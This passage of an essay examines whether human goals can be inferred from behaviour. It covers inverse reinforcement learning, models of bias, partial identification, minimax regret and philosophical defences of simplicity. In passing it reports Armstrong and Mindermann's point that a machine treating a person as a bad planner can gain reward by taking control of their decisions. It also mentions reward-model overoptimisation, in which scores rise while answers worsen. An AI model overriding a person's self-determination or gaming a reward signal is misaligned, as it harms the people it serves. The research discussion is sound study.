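Dennett attributes goals to people to predict what they will do, but Armstrong thinks that we often do so to give them what they want, and that an attribution can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. The degenerate pairs predict behaviour perfectly. A machine that knew everything people would ever do could therefore conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it would have made no factual error.

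This is hard to accept because knowing what people want clearly helps us predict them. Armstrong argues that we predict other people by using our own minds as a model. "He was tempted" is a short explanation for anyone who has been tempted, since most of the program is already in their head. People once explained the weather the same way and found "Thor is angry" a simple account of a storm, although to anything without human emotions, that account is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

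That may well be why attributing goals feels so natural. There could still be a fact about what the man wants, because his brain might contain something that deserves to be called a goal. But if Armstrong is right that a model can serve one of the two purposes well and the other badly, researchers should be able to find models that predict people better while getting their goals more wrong. An experiment described below found this.

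### Writing the biases down

The most direct way to use assumptions about planning is to write the biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away keeps only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Suppose k = 1, cake is worth 4 to the man when he eats it, and fruit is worth 7, but only the next day, when he feels better for it.

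| When he chooses | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| At the counter | 4 | 7/2 = 3.5 |
| A day ahead | 4/2 = 2 | 7/3 = 2.33 |

One set of values now explains why he takes cake at the counter and orders fruit in advance. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as his preferences, which implies that the canteen should serve fruit. Choosing the undiscounted values is a normative assumption, because another observer could keep every number in the table, call the discounted values his goal, and predict the same lunches.

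Their planner can also be *naive*, meaning it doesn't foresee its own temptation, or *sophisticated*, meaning it does. On the way to a vegetarian café, a naive walker takes the shortest route and ends up in the doughnut shop along it, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The algorithm infers the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. It gives each a uniform prior, so the priors don't favour simple goals.

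The Occam factor still penalises flexibility when the algorithm averages over possible values. In one experiment, 31 people explained the first walk and 40 explained the second, without knowing anything else about the walker. The algorithm rated temptation below both false beliefs and unusual preferences, because temptation explains these routes only if the values of the café and the doughnuts lie in a narrow range.

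In another experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, who ate doughnuts on two of them and reached the café on the third by avoiding the doughnut shop. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought he did. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, and the result does suggest that people don't just go by what someone chooses most often. But 27 of 50 people is close to an even split, so human judgement is not a very precise standard for the algorithm here. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

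### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

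Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead, using a neural network. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Any goal can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner, so they had to make assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar mazes, and then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the goal in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, the observer assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

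Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goal. The version with known goals averaged 89.5 per cent and the version that started near optimality averaged 86.4 per cent. Training the same network to assume noisy rationality gave 79.7 per cent, and training it to assume perfect planning gave 67.0 per cent.

The next table covers a demonstrator who really was optimal. For each method, the table shows the share of moves it predicted correctly in mazes with rearranged walls and the share of the maximum reward that its inferred goal would earn.

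| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no assumption of near-optimality | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumed in advance | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The order is reversed. Exact prediction is difficult because several moves are often equally good. Even so, the network in the first row, which had nothing to keep it near a sensible planner, found a planner and a goal that together predicted the demonstrator best, although the goal was almost worthless. Many behavioural economists would choose among these methods by their predictions, and would therefore have picked this one.

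Shah and colleagues concluded from the last row that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network outweighs the gain from learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm did very well when demonstrators made no random errors, even when the demonstrators were biased, but earned only 8.7 per cent with a noisily rational demonstrator. It averaged 71.9 per cent over all 12 demonstrators, well below both learned planners.

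### Mistakes that reveal a goal

An observer who models a bias correctly can use it to infer more precisely how much a person values something. If the man at the canteen never discounted the future and always chose fruit, the observer could infer only that fruit is worth more than 4 to him. But he takes cake at the counter, so fruit must be worth less than 8, and he orders fruit ahead, so it must be worth more than 6.

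*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea with eight simulated departures from perfect planning, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random noise. In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight could make a person's goal easier to infer than perfect planning did, if the observer modelled them correctly. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory.

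Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not speed mattered much to them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. There were four possible goals. After watching the far-sighted driver, the observer typically gave the true goal a probability of about 0.25, no better than guessing, compared with about 0.50 after watching the short-sighted one (both figures converted from logarithms). They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

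The benefit can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed noisy rationality but the person had a systematic bias, the inferences could be worse than keeping the prior and ignoring the behaviour. They were often much better when the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. The canteen example shows why, since for any positive k the man's two choices imply that he values fruit more than cake. An observer with the wrong k therefore misjudges how much more he values it, but still identifies the lunch he prefers.

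All these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to score inferences about real participants, they would have needed to know what each one truly wanted, which they could have learned only by trusting some other model of how people act and report their goals.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies people who share a goal but differ in patience. For instance, doctors in intensive care take patients off ventilators at different speeds, and the faster ones may simply give more weight to immediate changes. Earlier theorems showed that two levels of patience can identify a reward up to a constant if the observer knows both discount factors, but observers usually don't know them.

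In the bakery example, the friend used the woman's behaviour at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.4 to work out that the step from the bakery was worth 2 more to her than being at home. If he had wrongly believed that the second discount factor was 0.1, he would have found a reward that fits both observations perfectly but makes that step worth only 1.25 more. Under this reward, the long way is worth 0.24 more than the direct way during the roadworks, so he would send her past the bakery when she should go straight home.

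Yao and colleagues proved that when experts are noisily rational and the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. In practice, when they had more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward at all, so the data can often reveal a wrong guess about patience. This does not test the assumption that the experts share a goal. A doctor who removes ventilators early, for example, may care more about comfort than colleagues do.

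One of their algorithms keeps Ng and Russell's penalty on the size of the rewards. It requires the reward to make every expert's behaviour optimal, and uses the penalty only to help choose among the rewards that do. Defenders of this approach would give simplicity the same limited role.

### How much a small error can cost

Every model of human planning is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors an observer can tolerate. They proved that if the observer assumes noisy rationality, the inferred reward is certain to have the right optimal policies if and only if the person, whatever their goal, takes every action sometimes and the best action most often in every situation.

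So if fruit is better for the man, and temptation at the counter only raises how often he chooses cake from 20 to 40 per cent, the observer can ignore temptation and still learn that he wants fruit. If temptation raises it to 60 per cent, he chooses the worse option most often, as the daily smoker does, and the inference fails.

An observer who needs to rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best, needs a more accurate model of how the person plans. The model can then have the wrong value of β but no other error. A model that assumes perfect planning can't have any errors.

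Mistakes about a person's patience, or about how they think the world works, are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward 0.5 away from the true one, as long as actions have some effect. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

The proof uses two rewards that lead to the same behaviour at the person's real discount factor but are at the maximum distance of 1 when compared at the observer's. The observer sees the same behaviour and infers the same reward for both, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two. If the comparison uses the person's real discount factor instead, a similar argument applies to rewards that lead to the same behaviour under the observer's model.

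Tiny errors in recording behaviour can be just as bad. A noisily rational man with β = 1 takes cake 50.025 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.001 more to him than fruit, and 49.975 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.001 less. Misrecording five choices in 10,000 could therefore reverse the goal inferred from his behaviour.

These are worst cases, and the last one concerns a man who hardly cares what he eats. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof about small changes in behaviour depends on rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. Chan and colleagues could find that a roughly correct model is often good enough because they measured average errors. The average is probably the better guide for a canteen, but someone building a machine that will act on inferred goals in many new situations has more reason to worry about the worst case.

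Skalse and Abate show that preferring simple rewards doesn't help an observer whose model is slightly wrong if the observer must find exactly the right optimal policies, or the right ranking of policies, for every possible goal. Any rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, including "take the simplest", succeeds under exactly the same conditions. If the observer only wants the inferred reward to be close to the true one, a good rule can at most halve the worst error that comes from ambiguity, by choosing a reward in the middle of those that fit. Skalse and Abate leave open that looking for simple goals could still help if people's true goals are usually simple, because the observer may then seldom meet the bad cases.

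### Looking inside Alice

An observer who can see how a person reaches a decision may need fewer assumptions about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, the poker player whose call fits both wanting Bob's money and wanting to flatter him by losing. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat hers.

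They write out two programs that Alice might be running. One calls if the cards give her more than an even chance of winning, and the other calls if Bob's confident play suggests she has less. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who could read the code would know at once which Alice was playing for money.

The code is easy to read because the programmer gave its parts names such as "P_win", but the parts of a brain have no such labels. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a quantity in Alice's brain that depends on her cards, and she calls whenever it exceeds one half. She wants the money if the quantity is her estimate of the chance that she will win, but she wants to lose if it is her estimate of the chance that she will lose. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the old problem of how something inside an agent comes to stand for something outside it, known as symbol grounding.

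The neuroscientist could compare the quantity with the results of many hands. If it tends to be high when Alice goes on to win, it looks like an estimate of her chance of winning. This conclusion assumes that her estimates are usually right, as Davidson's principle of charity recommends. Most people would grant that assumption, which is much weaker than assuming that people want whatever they choose most often.

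It would not settle every case. A scan of the man at the canteen might show one process that values the dishes and another that boosts the appeal of whatever is in front of him. That would be good evidence against the explanation that his tastes simply change, but the canteen would still have to decide whether the first process expresses what he wants and the second interferes with it.

Researchers have started to combine behaviour with other evidence. Fuławka and colleagues (2026) studied people's stated reasons for risky choices, and the evaluation of language model agents examined the agents' internal representations. Both approaches require someone to interpret what a sentence or an internal pattern means.

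### Whose assumptions?

If behaviour can't establish these assumptions, in practice the people who build the models supply them. A designer who worries about diet will find it obvious that choosing cake is the mistake, while one who thinks people plan their lives too carefully may think the same of choosing fruit. Each can write a planner that fits the man's choices and then report what he wants as a finding from the data.

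Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, which makes this worry worse. Asking the man to judge himself doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so whoever writes the questionnaire also has some influence over the answer.

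If a machine can act on its assumptions, wrongly assuming that a person is irrational could harm them more than wrongly guessing what they want for lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that models a person as a bad planner can earn more reward on that person's behalf by taking control of their decisions. Their formal model contains nothing about self-determination that would count against this.

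These problems don't justify going back to simplicity, which isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the language used to measure it. When an assumption is stated, people can at least dispute it. For example, the canteen can publish the rule that orders made a day ahead count for more, and anyone who eats there can object.

Some assumptions also deserve more trust than others. Hardly anyone would object to treating a walk to a closed café as a mistake. The investigator's values matter most when a person knows all the relevant facts and still chooses differently at different times. The canteen could ask the man to pick the rule himself. But if he agrees on Sunday that his advance orders should count, then asks for cake at the counter on Monday, the canteen must again decide which choice to trust.

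## Keeping every goal that fits the behaviour

The canteen could keep every goal that fits the man's choices and some believable assumptions, then look for lunches acceptable under all of them, so it may not have to decide which choice to trust. Econometricians call the first step *partial identification*, which means reporting the whole set of hypotheses consistent with the data and assumptions. On this view the observer needs no simplicity criterion, because it never picks a single goal.

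### Manski's complaint about Occam's razor

Suppose the canteen surveys its customers, 80 per cent of them reply, and half of those who reply prefer fruit. Then between 40 and 60 per cent of all customers prefer fruit, and surveying more people at the same response rate will not narrow the range. Researchers usually get a single figure by assuming that the people who didn't reply are like those who did. Dominitz and Manski (2025) remark in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that this assumption is attractive under Occam's razor because it is so simple, although it is often hard to believe.

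The econometrician Charles Manski has argued for decades that researchers should report the range of conclusions that fit their data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he objects that people who invoke Occam's razor rarely define simplicity, and says he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions, a question he thinks philosophers of science have not addressed. The economist Milton Friedman accepted that choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well must be partly arbitrary, but never explained why a scientist should choose just one.

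Manski is concerned with hypotheses that would fit equally well even with unlimited data, such as those about why the woman passes the bakery. The usual practical reason for preferring simplicity, that it prevents overfitting, therefore doesn't address his concern.

### Three presents

A friend still needs a rule for acting on a set of possible goals. Suppose he wants to buy the woman a birthday present, and knows only that she wants bread, enjoys the walk or is avoiding her neighbour. The table shows what each present would be worth to her under each goal. Her regret is how much less the present she gets is worth to her than the best of the three would be under the same goal.

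| Present | Bread | Walk | Neighbour | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread delivery | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Umbrella | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If the friend considers bread the simplest goal and acts on it alone, he buys the bread delivery. Under the *maximin* rule, he chooses the present whose lowest possible value is highest, which is the umbrella. The umbrella is never useless, but if she wants bread it is worth 7 less than the delivery. Under *minimax regret*, he chooses the present whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is the bicycle. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic.

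Manski also considers maximising expected value, for a decision maker who finds a probability distribution over the possibilities credible. If the three goals are equally likely, the bicycle has the highest expected value, at 4.67. He calls all three rules reasonable but none optimal.

When a decision can be split between options, the best choice under minimax regret is usually a mixture. Let F be the largest amount by which fruit could be better for the man than cake, and C the largest amount by which cake could be better than fruit. Under Manski's formula, fruit's share is F / (F + C). In the example where the man took cake 60 times in 100 at the counter and 45 times in 100 when ordering ahead, fruit is worth 0.20 more if he is biased towards the present, and cake is worth 0.41 more if he is too virtuous when he plans. The canteen should therefore serve fruit on about 33 days in 100. It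 would lose at most 0.13 per lunch, compared with 0.20 if it served only cake and 0.41 if it served only fruit. Oddly, the man would then eat cake on about 67 days in 100, which is more often than he chose it in either situation.

### When the unknown is what counts as good

Manski's planner gets the measure of welfare from society and a set of possible facts from researchers, but is unsure which of those possibilities are true. An observer inferring goals is unsure about the measure itself, which makes the rules less reliable.

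Adding the same amount to every value under one goal changes none of the woman's choices. But if we add 4 to every value in the walk column, the bicycle's lowest value rises to 5 and maximin switches from the umbrella to the bicycle. Maximin therefore depends on a quantity that we can't infer from her behaviour. Regret avoids this problem because it only compares presents under the same goal.

Regret depends on the units. If she plans perfectly, her choices don't reveal the scale of her rewards either, and doubling the bread column makes the bread delivery the minimax-regret choice. Regret also depends on what else is for sale. Suppose the shop adds a book of local walks, worth 10 to her if she likes walking and nothing otherwise. The book's largest regret is 10, so the friend won't buy it. But adding it raises the bicycle's largest regret to 8 and leaves the umbrella's at 7, so he should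 now buy the umbrella.

Some experimental evidence favours regret. Companies often train language models to score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained to predict which answers people prefer. If the training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guarded against every reward within a certain distance of the learned one. When a gold-standard reward model evaluated the answers, guarding against the largest regret reached a peak score of 1.43, guarding against the lowest value reached 0.79, and a standard method with no such guard reached 1.20. But their set of rewards surrounds a single best guess, so the experiment compares the two rules without testing what happens when an observer keeps every goal that fits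 the behaviour.

### A method for sets of rewards

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli apply minimax reasoning to inferred goals. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward function. For example, a demonstration might show that the person comes within some margin of the best possible total reward, or a comparison might show that they prefer one course of action to another. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form the *feasible set*. The observer then states what the reward will be used for, defines a loss for getting that wrong, and chooses whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over the set. The observer can use this worst-case loss, which they call the *uninformativeness* of the evidence, to judge whether it is safe to act or better to collect more evidence.

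Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more a person values one policy than another. It finds the smallest and largest values of this difference, m and M, across the rewards in the set, then reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the largest possible error, (M − m)/2. They prove that, with high probability, it estimates both figures to any desired accuracy, using data and computation that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires that at least one reward satisfies every constraint by some margin.

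They tested it on a simulated traveller on a three-lane road who values passing balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The algorithm used six pieces of evidence to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The feasible set allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could have been off by up to 0.82. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward from the set could have been off by up to 1.64. But the range included zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy she preferred.

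One advantage of measuring losses is that it shows when a disagreement between goals is unimportant. Suppose that under one goal cake is worth 1 and fruit 0, and under another fruit is worth 1 and cake 0.9. The best lunch depends on the goal, but always serving cake loses at most 0.1. For an example like this, Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture would be better. That appears to be a slip, because it loses 0.5 under the first goal. The minimax regret choice is to serve cake ten times in eleven, which loses at most about 0.09.

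They also show that if the observer must provide a single reward function, the safest one may lie outside the feasible set. That is, the best compromise between the goals a person might have can be a goal that their behaviour rules out.

### If anything could be the goal

The main objection to keeping every goal is that there may be far too many. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, so the set then contains every goal and its negation. Suppose the friend allows the three presents to have any values between −1 and 1. Each present could then be worth −1 while another is worth 1, so all three have the same lowest value and the same largest regret, and he can do no better than choose at random.

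Collecting more of the same kind of evidence wouldn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible people would leave the same records but want different actions, any method based only on those records must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

Some of the extra goals don't affect minimax regret. If the woman wants nothing, for example, every present is equally good and has a regret of zero. This possibility does disable maximin, because no present can then have a lowest value above zero, and all three presents in the table tie. The reversed goals are harmful because they make the best present the worst one.

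The natural reply is that nobody has to take all these goals seriously. Dominitz and Manski say that an intelligent decision maker, in choosing which possibilities to consider, should avoid both unfounded certainty and the "nihilist" mistake of ignoring credible information. Most people would say we have credible information that the woman is not trying to be as miserable as possible. But Dominitz and Manski admit that calling for a credible set of possibilities is still vague, because the word "credible" is vague.

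### Assumptions that shrink the set

One modest assumption is that people don't do too badly at pursuing their own goals. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, limit how much value each demonstrator loses and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that the truly best policy can be close to optimal under the remaining rewards even when no demonstrator is, as long as the demonstrators' different mistakes rule out enough wrong rewards.

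In one experiment, simulated travellers crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one. Kim and colleagues measured how much value the truly best route seemed to lose under the inferred reward. That loss fell from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits one reward to everyone's noisy choices barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

However, the limits have to be true, and Kim and colleagues concede that they may be unknown in practice. Suppose the man always takes cake at the counter and always chooses fruit when he orders ahead, and does each equally often. Whether he wants fruit or cake, he gets it half the time. A limit that lets him lose half the attainable value keeps both goals, so the canteen still can't tell which he has. A limit of 40 per cent removes both and keeps the goal of having cake at the counter and fruit when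 he orders ahead, which rules out temptation by assumption. For the daily smoker, any limit short of total failure rules out the wish to quit. Assuming a limit removes absurd reversals, but it doesn't help where people seriously disagree about what someone wants.

Another option is to assume that several people, or one person in several settings, share a goal. Manski gives a medical example in which three clinicians' records put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 0.5 and 0.6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists extra environments as one way to narrow down a reward. But shared goals only help an observer who has already assumed something about planning.

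The observer can also believe some of what people say. If the woman says she dislikes walking, and the friend believes her, he can delete the walk column. Maximin and minimax regret, which had disagreed, then both choose the bicycle, even though the friend still doesn't know whether she wants bread.

Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", the stronger any of these assumptions is, the less credible the conclusion. The observer still needs normative assumptions in his approach, but can stop ruling out goals once the same action would serve all the remaining ones well enough, which may be long before only one is left.

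### Weighting the goals

Neither maximin nor minimax regret takes account of how likely each goal is. A friend who is almost sure that the woman wants bread would therefore prefer to maximise expected value. To do that, he needs a prior over her possible goals, and simplicity is an obvious source of one.

Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its prior probability. If the bread goal is one bit shorter than each of the others, it has a probability of 0.5, and the bicycle still has the highest expected value, at 5.25 against 5 for the bread delivery. If the bread goal is two bits shorter, its probability is two thirds, and the bread delivery has the highest expected value, at 6.67 against 5.83 for the bicycle. A simplicity prior is less drastic than picking the simplest goal, but a single bit can still change which present is best. The choice of description language can easily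 add or remove a bit.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that there is usually a credible basis for choosing a prior, and giving every goal equal weight doesn't avoid the problem. If the friend lists rye bread, white bread and buns as separate goals, the bread goals together have a probability of 0.6 instead of a third, and the delivery wins. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows the same problem with reward functions. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed any behaviour.

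They replace this with a prior that treats all policies alike, and average the rewards that fit the behaviour. The average is the trivial goal of acting as the person already acts, whether she is a perfect planner or noisily rational. In a simulated grid where the controls had been reversed, a policy based on the average mostly repeated the expert's old moves. An observer who avoids favouring any goal in this way therefore recommends the person's existing habits, including her mistakes.

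Simplicity can still affect the inference when the observer leaves out the weights, because people tend to leave out goals that seem too strange or too complicated to mention, which gives those goals a weight of zero. The friend's table has three columns because he never considered that the woman might be counting lamp posts or avoiding streets with an even number of trees. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the worst-case rule also needs a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise every policy could have infinite regret. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

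## Does simplicity lead to the truth, and does it depend on language?

Simplicity therefore influences even observers who try not to rely on it, although Manski sees no good reason to think it leads to the truth. Some philosophers and learning theorists do defend a preference for simplicity, but mostly in science and statistics, and their reasons may not apply to inferring goals.

In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) asked whether four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical science also justify appealing to it in support of physicalism or nominalism, which denies that abstract objects such as numbers exist. None of the accounts extended naturally to either position, which suggested to him that parsimony is usually not evidence for anything in philosophy.

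### More probable data and better predictions

According to Steel's review of Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober offers two justifications for preferring simplicity, and neither assumes that the world is simple. One is that a simpler hypothesis sometimes makes the data more probable.

Suppose a man takes up running and gives up alcohol in the same week. He may have one new goal, getting fit, or two unrelated ones, enjoying the park and saving money. Suppose also that each goal has a 1 per cent chance of arising in a given week and, if it arises, an 80 per cent chance of producing each change it could explain. A single goal produces both changes with probability 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, and two separate goals do so with probability (0.01 × 0.8)² = 0.000064. The single goal therefore makes the changes 100 times as probable. In the first week of January, each goal might instead have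 a 50 per cent chance of arising. The probabilities would then be 0.32 and 0.16, and the single goal would make the changes only twice as probable. Sober accepts that arguments from simplicity always depend on local assumptions like these.

This justification works for goals that give the behaviour different probabilities, but not for two planner-reward pairs that share a policy, because each action has the same probability under both pairs. An observer could still give the simpler pair a higher prior, but Sober's argument was meant to avoid assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable.

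Sober's other justification is that models with fewer parameters can predict new data better, and AIC estimates how well a model will predict such data. *Simplicity in Model Selection* (Norton, 2012) gives the example of a population that is half female and a random sample of 100 that contains 57 women. Setting the female share at 57 per cent instead of 50 raises the log-likelihood of this sample by 0.98. On a new sample of 100, it would lower the log-likelihood by 0.99 on average. Over many samples, the apparent gain and the later loss each average about a half, and AIC's penalty of 1 per parameter is their sum.

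Norton stresses that deriving this penalty doesn't require assuming a principle of simplicity, only that the sample is large and that the truth is one of the hypotheses the model allows. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, also doubts the argument that parsimony matters because methods like AIC count parameters and behave well in large samples.

An observer who had fitted a parameter to a chance pattern in earlier lunches at the canteen could discover the error by watching new ones. New lunches wouldn't help him if he had mistaken changing tastes for present bias, because both explanations predict the same lunches.

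### Simplicity as background knowledge

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that good appeals to simplicity are shorthand for unstated facts. Suppose someone finds a line of left and right footprints on a beach. One bird probably made them, although two one-legged birds hopping one behind the other could also have done so. Further along, tracks cross the sand in all directions. A single busy bird would again be the simpler explanation, but most people would infer a flock. In both cases, people rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

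Norton finds the same pattern in astronomy. When nineteenth-century astronomers sighted a new comet, they first fitted a parabola to its path, then an ellipse, and then a hyperbola. This order reflected what they knew about comets. They never began with a straight line, the usual starting point for fitting curves, because gravity makes a straight path very unlikely.

This view explains a lot about how people infer goals. The friend thinks of bread before lamp posts because he has met many people who like bread and nobody who counts lamp posts. If he learned that the woman was surveying the street lighting for the council, he would change his mind, although the goal of counting lamp posts would be no shorter to describe.

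But people can't watch goals producing behaviour the way they can watch birds making tracks. The friend believes many people like bread because he has seen them buy it and heard them praise it, and he assumed they were acting sensibly and telling the truth. Any background facts about goals already depend on some assumption about planners. In *The Facts of the Matter*, Steel (2005) objects to Norton's theory on the grounds that the main disputes about induction are about its proper standards and aims, which facts can't settle. That objection is especially strong for goals, since two observers can agree on every fact about the man's lunches and still disagree about which ones were mistakes.

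Norton does accept a practical reason to start with simple hypotheses even in a complicated world: new evidence tends to refute them sooner if they are wrong. "She wants bread" is a good first guess by this standard, because her walks after the bakery closed would soon count against it. A goal of zero is even simpler, but none of her walks could refute it if the observer pairs it with a planner that just follows her policy.

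### A guarantee from learning theory

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity by asking what a learner needs in order to learn reliably. The learner sees a random sample of m cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and picks a rule from some class. The *sample error* of a rule is the share of these cases it gets wrong, and its *true error* is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ, for every rule in the class at once, by at most a constant times

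√((d − ln δ) / m),

where d is the VC dimension of the class. If this margin is small, the rule with the lowest sample error will be nearly as good as the best rule in the class. No such guarantee exists if d is infinite. A learner who wants the guarantee therefore has to keep the class simple. Sterkenburg calls this a *means-ends* argument, because simplicity is only a means to reliable learning.

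Following the argument to its limit would mean choosing a class with a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends the argument to *regularization*, which means trading fit against simplicity. The learner keeps a rich class but divides it into a sequence of smaller classes. She then picks the rule with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty. The penalty grows with the VC dimension of the smaller class the rule comes from.

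Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and let δ = 0.05. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the guaranteed margin is about 44 per cent smaller than it would be without regularization, but if the best rule is not found until the 100th, the margin is only about 2 per cent larger. If a learner picks a rule from an early class and it fits the sample badly, she also has good reason to think that the class is poor and that she should start again.

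This is a partial answer to Norton, who thinks an order of simplicity helps only if it matches the facts. Sterkenburg replies that regularization can be a good strategy even for a learner who doesn't believe the early classes contain the best rule. He concedes that the theory doesn't determine how to divide the rich class, and that it covers only predictive accuracy on cases from one stable source.

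That last restriction is decisive for goals, because two planner-reward pairs with the same policy have the same sample error and the same true error. Learning theory evaluates a rule only by the answers it gives, so it treats the two pairs as one rule. Regularization might help the canteen predict the man's lunches more reliably, but it would not help the canteen learn which ones he regrets.

The theory would apply if someone supplied answers about regret. The canteen could ask customers to mark which of their past lunches were mistakes, train an algorithm to predict the marks, and check its predictions against new ones. But the canteen would be making the normative assumption that customers judge their own lunches correctly.

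### Occam algorithms and their opposites

Suppose the canteen collects marks for 1,455 randomly chosen lunches, and the algorithm finds a rule of at most 100 bits that agrees with all of them. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such rules. A rule that is wrong about at least 5 per cent of lunches has at most a 0.95¹⁴⁵⁵ chance of agreeing with every mark. The probability that any rule this bad agrees with every mark is therefore below 2¹⁰¹ × 0.95¹⁴⁵⁵, or about 1 per cent. The algorithm's rule is probably approximately correct, and computer scientists call this *PAC learning*.

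In 1987, Blumer and colleagues used this reasoning to define *Occam algorithms*. When the true rule has length ℓ, an Occam algorithm quickly finds a rule that agrees with all m cases and has a length of at most

ℓ^c × m^α,

where c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The algorithm doesn't have to find the shortest rule, which can take far too long. Blumer and colleagues proved that any class of rules with an Occam algorithm is efficiently learnable, and many readers took this as a justification of Occam's razor.

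Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, rejects that reading. The calculation for the canteen used the number of rules but not their lengths, so it would work just as well for 2¹⁰¹ rules of a million bits each. Herrmann proves a similar theorem for an algorithm that considers only the most complex rules. By the same reasoning, that theorem would justify preferring complexity. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi makes a related point by giving every rule a serial number and considering only the rules with prime numbers. Most of these rules are very long, but there are few enough of them for the proof to work, and a random set of the same density would also work.

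In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann's algorithm often makes no sense, because there is no most complex rule when rules can be any length. They also point out that a small set of rules is useful only if it contains the true rule or something close to it. The length limit of an Occam algorithm is never below ℓ, so the true rule is always within it. A learner who doesn't know ℓ can start with the shortest rules and keep raising the limit. But someone who picks a million long rules at random has no reason to think the true rule is among them.

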